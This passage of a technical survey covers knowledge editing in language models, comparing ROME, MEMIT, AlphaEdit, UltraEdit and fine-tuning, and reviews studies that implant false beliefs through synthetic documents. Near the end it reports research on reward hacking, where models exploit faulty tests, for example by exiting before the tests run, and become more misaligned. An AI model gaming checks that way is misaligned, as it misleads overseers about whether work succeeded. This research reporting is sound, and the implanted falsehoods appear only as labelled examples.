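MEND's specificity is high only because its 10,000 edits left the model practically unchanged. ROME's scores are near 50% on all three measures, which is a sign of collapse, because a model that no longer distinguishes between the two answers prefers each about half the time. On zsRE, where the right answer must rank first, ROME's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Fine-tuning inserted the facts, but the edited model's text became extremely repetitive.

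ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. With few edits it generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it forces the layer all the way to its target. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, where 10,000 edits gave 97.2% efficacy and 70.8% specificity. Mixing different types of fact in one batch neither helped nor hurt. Some types were harder to edit than others, and which sport an athlete plays was difficult to change with every method.

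### A direction that is right at one layer and wrong at another

MEMIT computes the gap at the last edited layer and updates each earlier edited layer to shift its output in that same direction. The layers in between transform this shift, so adding $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the last edited layer by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian between the two. $J\delta$ points in the same direction as $\delta$ only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $J$ with a positive eigenvalue, and there is no reason to expect that.

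*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect on Llama3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 CounterFact edits. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8 of this model. The cosine in the table compares the direction of each layer's push with the direction of the change it causes at layer 8. The other columns give the gap remaining at layer 8 after each edit, as a percentage of the original gap.

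| Layer edited | Cosine | Gap left by MEMIT | Gap left if each layer aims for the whole gap | Gap left by forward replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 96 | 119 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 91 | 90 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 83 | 74 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 69 | 56 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 36 | 23 | 3 |

Geometry explains why layer 4 contributes so little. If a push reaches layer 8 at a cosine of 0.34 to the gap, even the best step size leaves $\sqrt{1-0.34^2}$, or 94%, of the gap. A push that arrives with more than 0.68 times the length of the gap leaves the model further from its target than before. This happened when Liu and colleagues tried to use layer 4 to close the whole gap at once.

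MEMIT works at all because the cosines are positive. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the symmetric part of $J$ is positive definite, which is a much weaker condition than the eigenvector one. They expect it to fail more often over longer distances, so adding progressively earlier layers brings diminishing returns. But editing layer 8 alone still left 55% of the gap.

A gradient would avoid this problem for small steps, because backpropagation gives each layer its own direction. MEMIT uses gradient descent at only one layer, then copies the result to the others.

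Their remedy, forward replay, uses gradient descent to find the target vector at the first edited layer instead of the last. They then run the model forward from that vector and use the later layers' outputs as those layers' targets. These targets are compatible with each other because they come from a single forward pass. The extra computation covers only four layers.

Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in one batch, and counted an answer only if the model generated it exactly. BLUE, an earlier remedy, runs a separate search at the first and last edited layers, which doubles the cost of finding the targets. The last column gives how often the model's top-ranked output on other prompts stayed the same. All figures are percentages:

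| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Other prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 77.5 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT with forward replay | 99.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.0 | 44.4 | 71.2 |
| AlphaEdit with forward replay | 99.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 |

Forward replay improved every measure, but it beat BLUE by less than one point on CounterFact paraphrases. On zsRE paraphrases it beat BLUE by about six points (84.3% against 78.2%), and the share of other prompts with an unchanged top output rose from 45.3% with MEMIT to 75.6% with forward replay. One drawback is that the first layer now makes most of the change, which is no longer spread evenly across layers.

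### Collapse under one edit after another

A batch formula needs all the facts in advance, but corrections to a model in use arrive over time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At intervals, they checked whether the model retained its earlier edits and could still do ordinary language tasks.

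They found that almost all of ROME's new edits succeeded at first, while neighbouring facts and earlier edits gradually degraded. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost nearly all its previous edits, could no longer do the language tasks, and could not be edited further. MEMIT, used on one fact at a time, reached this point after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and forgot about a third as many facts as ROME before then. Fine-tuning caused no sudden collapse, but the model retained only a handful of its earlier edits at any moment.

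With ROME, a single edit caused the sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues called such edits "disabling edits". On average, they changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did, and they ruined the model even when they came first in the series.

A follow-up, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these edits to the published code. ROME's formula uses the averaged key $k^*$ throughout, but the code used the key of the plain prompt, $k^\circ$, in two places:

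$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk^\circ)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^\circ}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator compares a key with itself and is always positive. In the code, the denominator compares two different keys, and if they have little in common, it can be close to zero and make the weight change enormous. Edits that disable the model may also account for the few very large increases in perplexity that seem to explain ROME's poor average in the comparison with forward pass shifting.

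Using the same key everywhere removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the corrected code achieved 97.9% efficacy and 96.2% generalisation, compared with 62.4% and 59.1% for the original code. Specificity, however, was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit was made on a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual damage remains, as expected from interference.

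*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the repair, editing with averaged keys, mostly fails on the facts that used to cause collapse, because the test prompt lacks the random text that came before the subject during editing. Adding such text to the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalisation reached only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

### AlphaEdit: keeping away from other keys

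ROME and MEMIT discount directions that are common in ordinary text. *AlphaEdit* removes them altogether. It takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collects their keys in a matrix $K_0$, and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero are directions that these keys hardly use, and $P$ is the projection onto them. A weight change of the form $\Delta W = MP$, for any matrix $M$, then satisfies

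$$(W + MP)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer returns its old values for all the protected keys, however large the change is. To protect earlier edits as well, AlphaEdit adds a penalty on changes at their keys, $K_{\text{past}}$, and another on the size of the weight change. The solution is

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\,(K_{\text{past}}K_{\text{past}}^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

The protection would be exact if the eigenvalues were exactly zero, but 100,000 varied keys will normally have some component in every direction, so AlphaEdit counts any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. The equation also only covers keys in the sample, and a neighbouring subject outside it can have a key that lies partly in the directions left open for edits.

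The main test made 2,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, in percentages, scored by comparing two answers:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

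The projection clearly prevented a collapse, but specificity still fell by more than 20 points, so the edits spread to neighbouring subjects. The advantage also depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT still had 98.6% efficacy and 63.6% specificity after the same series of edits. In results from Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit does slightly worse than MEMIT when the edits are made in a single batch, so it seems to help mainly when they are made over many rounds.

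Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Efficacy developed as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

If the results are taken at face value, all four models had collapsed by 5,000 edits, and GPT-J then recovered almost completely as edits continued. The paper suggests that the directions available for edits had filled up, but that wouldn't explain the recovery, since more edits are unlikely to free them. The paper leaves open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The 5,000-edit figures may be one too, because GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range.

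The evidence of damage to Llama3-8B is more consistent. By 10,000 edits, its score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text.

AlphaEdit also transferred well to Qwen2.5-3B (99.8% efficacy) but not to Gemma2-2B (45.3%). Suresh and Hariharan point to a normalisation step that Gemma applies after each feed-forward layer. It rescales the output, so the shift that reaches the residual stream is not the one the formula computes. This would affect every method here that adds a chosen vector. Phi-3 failed too, but it had scored 46% before any edit, so the test could hardly distinguish its old answers from the new ones.

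### Gradient edits at scale

All these methods search for a target vector by gradient descent, fact by fact. UltraEdit leaves out the search and uses the gradient itself. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, describe a procedure that needs one forward and one backward pass per fact:

1. Record the key $k_i$ and the upstream gradient $\delta_i$ at the token position where the model should give the answer.
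2. Normalise both by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, computed entry by entry over all edits so far. Call the results $\tilde k_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$.
3. Set the wanted shift to $v_i = -\eta\,\lVert\tilde k_i\rVert^2\,\tilde\delta_i$.
4. Solve for the weight change that best produces these shifts at the original keys, with a penalty on its size.

With the shifts as the columns of $V$, the last step gives

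$$\Delta W = V K^\top(KK^\top + I)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula with the identity in place of $\lambda C$, and a rescaled gradient in place of an optimised target. For one edit without normalisation, it reduces to

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\frac{\lVert k\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2 + 1}\;\delta\,k^\top$$

which is almost exactly a raw gradient edit. UltraEdit therefore shows what a raw gradient edit needs in order to scale, namely a correction for overlap between the edited keys and some control over the gradients' scale. Subtracting the mean may help in another way. If most edits push down a word like "the", that shared component cancels, leaving what is particular to each fact.

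Gu and colleagues argue that the running statistics serve the same purpose as MEMIT's matrix $C$. These statistics are a weaker substitute, since they come only from the edits and contain no information about ordinary text. Even so, Gu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed high through up to 2 million edits, far more than in earlier work, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. They also report that the method is more than seven times as fast as the previous best and uses less than a quarter of the memory, little enough to edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

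RLEdit, introduced in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), keeps a trained editor like MEND's. Such editors go out of date as edits change the model, so RLEdit trains its editor by treating the whole series of edits as a reinforcement learning problem. The editor can be a simple four-layer network. To apply an edit, RLEdit computes the gradient, passes it through the editor and adds the output to the weights.

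When Liu and colleagues tested RLEdit on Llama3-8B-Instruct, it produced the exact new answer on only 23.1% of the edited CounterFact prompts and changed the top output on about three quarters of the other prompts. However, they made all 2,000 edits in one batch, and RLEdit is trained to make edits in series.

### Fine-tuning on many facts

Fine-tuning may do poorly in these comparisons because of the order in which the model trains on the facts. In editing papers, the model usually trains on one fact until it has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary training passes over the whole set several times. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* calls these depth-first and breadth-first training, and compares them on the same 1,000 facts.

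The two keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) show why the order matters. If we fit the first edit exactly with an outer product and then the second, the second fact is correct, but at the first key the layer gives 0.64 of the wanted shift plus 0.6 of the other fact's. Depth-first training stops there. If we instead keep correcting each fact in turn, each further pass reduces the error at the first key to 36% of its previous value, and after five passes less than 2% of it remains. Repeated gradient steps on the full set thus approach the solution that MEMIT obtains by inverting a matrix.

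The experiment shows the same pattern. After depth-first training of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on five groups of 200 facts, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for at least 97% of every group. The next table gives zsRE results, in percentages, for three forms of fine-tuning. AdaLoRA restricts the weight change to a low rank. General ability is the average score on standard benchmarks.

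| Method | Order | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Depth-first | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 |
| FT-M | Breadth-first | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | Depth-first | 3.8 | 3.3 | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA | Breadth-first | 90.5 | 69.7 | 49.9 |
| FT-L | Depth-first | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| FT-L | Breadth-first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 23.5 |

FT-L fails either way because it trains on only one token of the answer. This matters for older comparisons, many of which use FT-L to represent fine-tuning.

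Order alone doesn't prevent damage to the rest of the model. Breadth-first FT-M scored 39.3 on general ability, well below the score of about 57 for a fourth method that inserted hardly any facts and so presumably left the model nearly intact. Averaging the gradient over a batch of facts at each step recovered much of the loss but slightly lowered performance on paraphrases. Averaging keeps what the facts' gradients have in common and reduces the erratic part of each.

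The choice of matrix had a similar effect. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* trained 160 different parts of LLaMA-3-8B separately, and almost all of them could learn the facts. This is further evidence that a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Results on paraphrases were best when early layers were trained, while general ability held up best with later ones. For LLaMA-3, the final choice was the feed-forward output matrix of layer 22, far above the layers that MEMIT edits.

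The resulting method, LocFT-BF, had an average editing success rate 33.7% above the best competing methods. It reportedly handled 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters without reducing the models' general ability. An earlier paper, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), claimed that lightly modified fine-tuning could match specialised editors on large sets of facts.

But breadth-first training trains on all the facts together, an advantage that sequential editors lack. When new facts arrive, it has to train again on the accumulated set, or at least on batches of new requests. This may take little enough compute to be practical, as its inventors argue, but it requires storing every past edit. AlphaEdit keeps only a summary of past keys, and UltraEdit keeps only running statistics.

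With such a file, one could also leave the weights unchanged and let the model look facts up when it answers. This approach, retrieval, depends on finding the right entry, adds text to every prompt, and can supply a fact that contradicts what the model's weights favour. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compares editing directly against retrieval and continued fine-tuning. Its test set, WikiBigEdit, has more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to Wikidata, and an automatic process extends it as the database changes. Real changes are a fairer test of upkeep than CounterFact's invented ones, which a working model should not learn.

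## Whether an edited model has learned the fact

After ROME edits GPT-2 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is. The edit may have changed only the output on that one prompt, or it may have created an association between the tower and Rome that survives rewording. Or the model may now use the new location to work out other things, such as how to reach the tower, as it would with a fact it believed. Efficacy and generalisation scores can distinguish a changed output from a changed association, but they don't test for belief.

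### Moving the Eiffel Tower

These prompts show what a full change of belief would require:

| Prompt after the edit | Answer that fits the edit | Names the tower? |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome | Yes |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | Rome | Yes |
| Across the street from the Eiffel Tower is | A landmark in Rome | Yes |
| The most famous iron tower in Rome is the | Eiffel Tower | No |
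| The most famous landmark in Paris is the | Something else | No |

The last two prompts should cause trouble, because the algebra of the edit limits its effect to prompts with a key like the one at the end of "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about an iron tower in Rome has no such key unless the layers below the edited one have already resolved the description to the Eiffel Tower. Without that key, the model gives the same answer as before the edit.

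Informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, are consistent with this prediction. When a prompt about Rome doesn't name the tower, the edited model writes about the Colosseum. When the prompt is about Paris, the model still places the tower there. Likewise, after an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model answers "English" if the prompt names her, but "French" if it describes her through one of her films.

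The result for nearby landmarks is more encouraging, because the edited model can write that the tower stands across from St Peter's Basilica, which was not part of the edit. But a vector that pushes any text about the tower towards Rome could produce the same sentence without any inference about geography. Such a push can also affect unrelated answers. After a similar edit to the Louvre, the model answers "Rome" when a prompt mentions the Louvre and then asks where Barack Obama is from.

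It isn't always clear which answers should change after an edit. If an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, someone may have moved it there, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there. The correct answers to questions about the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, for which he built the real tower, depend on which happened. The edit doesn't specify this, so an answer that fits either history shouldn't count as an error.

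### Ripple effects and gradient similarity

An edit's ripple effects are the other changes that should follow from it. Cohen and colleagues published a benchmark for them in 2023. MQuAKE, from the same year, uses multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. For example, "What language do people speak in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires both the tower's location and the language of that city.

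Gradients may help predict which of these answers will change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes GradSim, the cosine between the gradient for the original fact and the gradient for a related one. Across several models, editing methods and scoring rules, edits carried over to related facts better where GradSim was higher. GradSim was low when edits failed on questions with a negation or in another language, and when they spread too far.

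For a single feed-forward output matrix and one token from each prompt, the outer-product form splits this cosine into two parts:

$$\cos(\delta k^\top,\ \delta' k'^\top) = \cos(k, k')\,\cos(\delta, \delta')$$

Two facts have similar gradients only if both their keys and their upstream gradients are similar. Suppose we ask for the tower's country instead of its city, and the two questions' keys have a cosine of 0.9 while their upstream gradients have a cosine of 0.3. The cosine between their gradients is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. For the reverse question, both cosines could be around 0.1, which would give a gradient cosine of about 0.01.

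This also shows why one would expect some correlation. If $g$ is the gradient for the edit and $g'$ is the gradient for the *new* answer to a related question, a small raw gradient step lowers the loss on the related question by about $\eta\,\langle g, g'\rangle$. However, GradSim uses the facts as they were before the edit, so it measures whether the two facts depend on the same weights in a similar way, not whether the edit moves the related answer in the right direction. The paper says that it shows only a correlation, and it offers no method for improving ripple effects.

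A later method, CLaRE, doesn't use gradients. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) compares the hidden states of two facts at a single layer, the deepest one where a fact is still clearly represented. This takes one partial forward pass per fact, and the method stores one vector per fact instead of a gradient for the whole model. For feed-forward layers, this saves less storage than it might seem, because a short prompt's gradient there is fully determined by a few pairs of vectors. CLaRE keeps roughly the key half of the formula and drops the upstream gradient, so it can estimate which facts an edit might disturb, but probably not which way their answers will move.

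Edits can also damage facts that should have stayed the same. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) follows chains of connected facts outward from an updated one and counts how many correct answers become wrong. Such errors were still measurable five steps away. These distant errors persisted more in larger models, and the smallest instruction-tuned model was least affected. They could be general damage from the update rather than errors that spread along the chain. Either way, more capable models don't seem better at keeping an update from damaging other facts.

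### When the old answer comes back

An edit can pass the usual tests and still fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls this superficial editing, and tests it by putting one of three kinds of text before the edited prompt:

- A short Wikipedia summary of the old answer. If an edit moves a television network's headquarters from Toronto to London, the prompt begins with up to three sentences about Toronto.
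- The old answer repeated many times, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
- A question that contains the old fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The next table shows how often edited versions of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on CounterFact edits. All five methods had an efficacy of at least 98% on the plain prompts.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
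|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The test set contains only prompts that brought back the old answer after at least one edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary edits. They show that such prompts exist and often bring back the old answer after edits with other methods too. AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, yet it did worst on two of the three kinds.

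To find out where the old answer comes from, the researchers ran each edited model on the plain prompt and the altered one. They copied the residual stream from the altered run into the plain run, one layer and one token at a time. At the subject's last token, copying from the earlier layers made the new answer less likely. At the prompt's last token, copying from the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one.

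The effect at the subject is consistent with the geometry of the edit. Adding a paragraph about Toronto changes the key at the last token of the network's name, so the edited matrix returns less of the new vector. Logit lens results support this. The new answer was weaker at that token in roughly layers 5 to 15, although the old answer didn't become stronger than the new one there.

The old answer enters later, when some attention heads in the upper layers write it directly to the end of the prompt. When the researchers switched off the heads that did this most clearly in a ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The heads are therefore part of the cause, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them. The researchers also decomposed the heads' output matrices and found a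 small set of directions that decode to the old answer. Removing the top 10% of directions had a smaller effect, lowering the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

The paper interprets these heads as carriers of the original knowledge. All three kinds of text contain the old answer, so a simpler explanation is that the heads copy a word that has just appeared in the prompt. A model that had learned from ordinary training data that Tim Cook works for the BBC might also output "Apple" after the word had appeared ten times in its prompt. To separate the two explanations, one could put wrong answers before prompts about unedited facts and measure how often the model repeats them.

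### Scores that supply part of the answer

Some evaluations also make edits look more successful than they are by giving the model part of the answer. For an answer with several tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, a common score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ ranks first after the prompt and the correct } y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\,\big]$$

Under teacher forcing, the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. Suppose an edit should change an answer from "Boston" to "New York City" but has no effect. The model gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "New", which makes "York" easy to predict, and then "New York", which makes "City" easy to predict. The failed edit scores 67% because two of the three tokens are correct. In normal use, the model doesn't receive the correct tokens and still answers "Boston".

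The stricter score, which requires every token of the correct answer to rank first, would catch this failure but miss others. The test stops after the last of those tokens, so a model passes even if its full output would have been "Rome, or rather Paris".

AlphaEdit's two earlier results on CounterFact paraphrases were 94.2% when the test compared two answers and 44.4% when the model had to generate the exact answer. The scoring rule may also explain part of this gap, though the models and batch sizes differed too.

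Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and it can't score a set of directions or a piece of code that relies on the fact. Tests of belief therefore tend to use a second language model as a judge, which introduces its own errors.

### Editing compared with training on documents

The most thorough test of whether models believe inserted facts comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts fall into four groups:

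| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane, which seals its cracks |
| Obvious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. This addresses the problem of edits that leave their implications open. They then compared three ways of inserting it:

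1. Prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
2. AlphaEdit. They split the description into single-sentence claims and made an edit for each.
3. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. The researchers then trained the model to predict this text, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

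Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the inserted facts by giving them tasks that depend on a fact without asking about it. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also reason differently about safety rules in bakeries or how quickly commercial ovens wear out. Models given the facts through prompting or SDF passed these tests for most facts, while models edited with AlphaEdit generally failed. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of the story without the rest.

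Only SDF held up well when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. For the Kansas fact, the SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model said, correctly, that voters had defeated it.

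In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on belief in false facts inserted by SDF. The model switched between the false fact and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

The third kind of test examines the model's internal vectors. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these vectors to tell true statements from false ones on subjects unrelated to the inserted facts. For most facts inserted by prompting or SDF, the classifier labelled the false version true and the true version false. They then ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts inserted by the same method, and trained classifiers specifically to detect the false ones. These classifiers detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier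 events.

A classifier that can spot an inserted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One such classifier relied partly on signs of surprise, and words for surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) doesn't make beliefs any easier to establish. A model trained this way might be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts, and researchers have to rule these out with the same imperfect tests they use on any model.

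Whether a model treated the obvious falsehoods as true depended on the context. After SDF, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether such a model believes the law.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at more of a disadvantage than the other methods. AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, and many of the claims here were like "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin". Slocum and colleagues found that long sentences gave noisy keys, while short ones lacked the context to connect the claims. They tried many rewordings of each claim, which didn't help consistently. They also say AlphaEdit changes the feed-forward input matrix, whereas the published method changes the output matrix. This may be an error in the description, but if their code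 did the same, they didn't test the usual method. The results are strong evidence that AlphaEdit can't insert a complicated story, and weaker evidence about a simple fact such as the tower's location.

### Why many varied gradient steps do better

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) also uses gradients. One pass through its 40,000 documents at batch size eight takes 5,000 steps, while a raw gradient edit takes one step on one prompt. What do the extra steps add?

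Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because repeating plain gradient steps on one prompt in one output matrix doesn't change the fraction of the shift that carries over to a paraphrase.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact nearly as well as the others, but did much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Performance on those tasks improved as the documents became more varied.

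The outer-product formula suggests why. Over a whole set of documents, the gradient for one output matrix is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{d}\sum_{i} \delta_{d,i}\,k_{d,i}^\top$$

where $d$ runs over the documents and $i$ over the tokens in each. For the Eiffel Tower, one document might give directions from the Colosseum, another might list the towers of Rome, and a third might describe Paris without its tower. Each contributes its own keys and its own target tokens. The document about the towers of Rome trains the reverse question directly, because "Eiffel" is now a token the model has to predict. Gradient terms that appear in many contexts add up, while those particular to one wording tend to average out.

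Synthetic documents spell out many consequences of the fact, so a model may answer some indirect questions by recalling those consequences rather than inferring them. Recall is a less likely explanation for some of the more remote effects. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how easily astronomers would find planets around other stars. But in general, it remains unclear how much a model recalls and how much it infers.

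One experiment suggests that rank-one weight changes can insert a fact. SDF normally trains LoRA adapters, which are low-rank additions to the model's weight matrices, here of rank 64. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the rank to one, a single pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored strong belief. A raw gradient edit based on a single token also has rank one. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right pair of vectors for each matrix rather than the limit on rank, at least if one can change several matrices. A gradient from one prompt contains too little information to find those vectors.

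The model's prior beliefs affect the result too. The probability the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted how well SDF worked, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor. An improbable target gives a large gradient, but that doesn't mean the model will learn the fact easily.

Another result suggests that gradient steps can store a fact without making the model believe it. When Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as false, this weakened the model's belief only in the obvious falsehoods. But when they trained the model on conversations that instructed it to *pretend* the fact was true, it no longer believed the fact once they removed the instruction. The loss falls in both cases. They suggest that the pretending model learns the fact as part of a role, which would leave its ordinary answers unchanged.

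### What the documents cost

The documents average about 500 tokens, so a full set contains about 20 million tokens. Generating one set cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding training. ROME takes a few seconds per fact on GPT-J and needs only a prompt and a new answer.

Models typically began to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible facts, several passes through a small set worked about as well as one pass through a large one. Obvious falsehoods needed more varied documents. For a false claim about programming practice, belief measured with open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with repeated passes through 2,000.

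SDF also causes its own kind of spillover. A model trained only on the documents brought up the inserted fact in conversations that had little to do with it. For example, after learning a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, a model might mention the drug when asked for advice on careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this. Starting each document with a fixed marker, which the model doesn't have to predict, reduced it further, apparently because the model learned to bring up the fact mainly after the marker. The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

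*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to get some of these benefits without training a new model for each fact. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat facts in that position as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the belief more easily when challenged with arguments than it did after SDF with 10,000 documents per fact.

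### A belief that doesn't guide later learning

A model may pass all these tests and still not use the belief as a person would expect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored, such as by making a program exit before its tests run. Earlier work had found that models trained in settings that reward hacking can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt can prevent this, presumably because the behaviour no longer implies bad intentions.

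Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief inserted beforehand would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments. By the usual tests, the model had learned the belief, since it spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate.

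The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, until it exploited the tests nearly every time. Its average misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs. Models that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 after the same training. The documents seem to have made the model more misaligned instead of protecting it.

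In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that had no previous connection to it. Models that later learned to hack did take on those views. They conclude that SDF can create new associations that guide later learning, but does not easily override existing ones. They suggest that their main set of documents may have strengthened the existing link between hacking and bad behaviour.

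Editing a fact usually means overriding an old answer, so this is a warning for fact editing too. But whether reward hacking is acceptable is a matter of values, and the model's existing association with it is probably broad and strong, while the location of one tower has fewer connections. None of these studies tested whether a model that believes the tower is in Rome would also *learn* differently from later text about Paris.

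### When a changed output is enough

Many uses of editing don't require a belief. If a company's chatbot keeps naming a director who has left, changing the answers to the few questions customers ask may be enough. Researchers who edit a model to test whether a component affects an answer also need only a change in the output. For these uses, an edit that takes seconds and leaves most other answers unchanged may be better than 20 million tokens of training.

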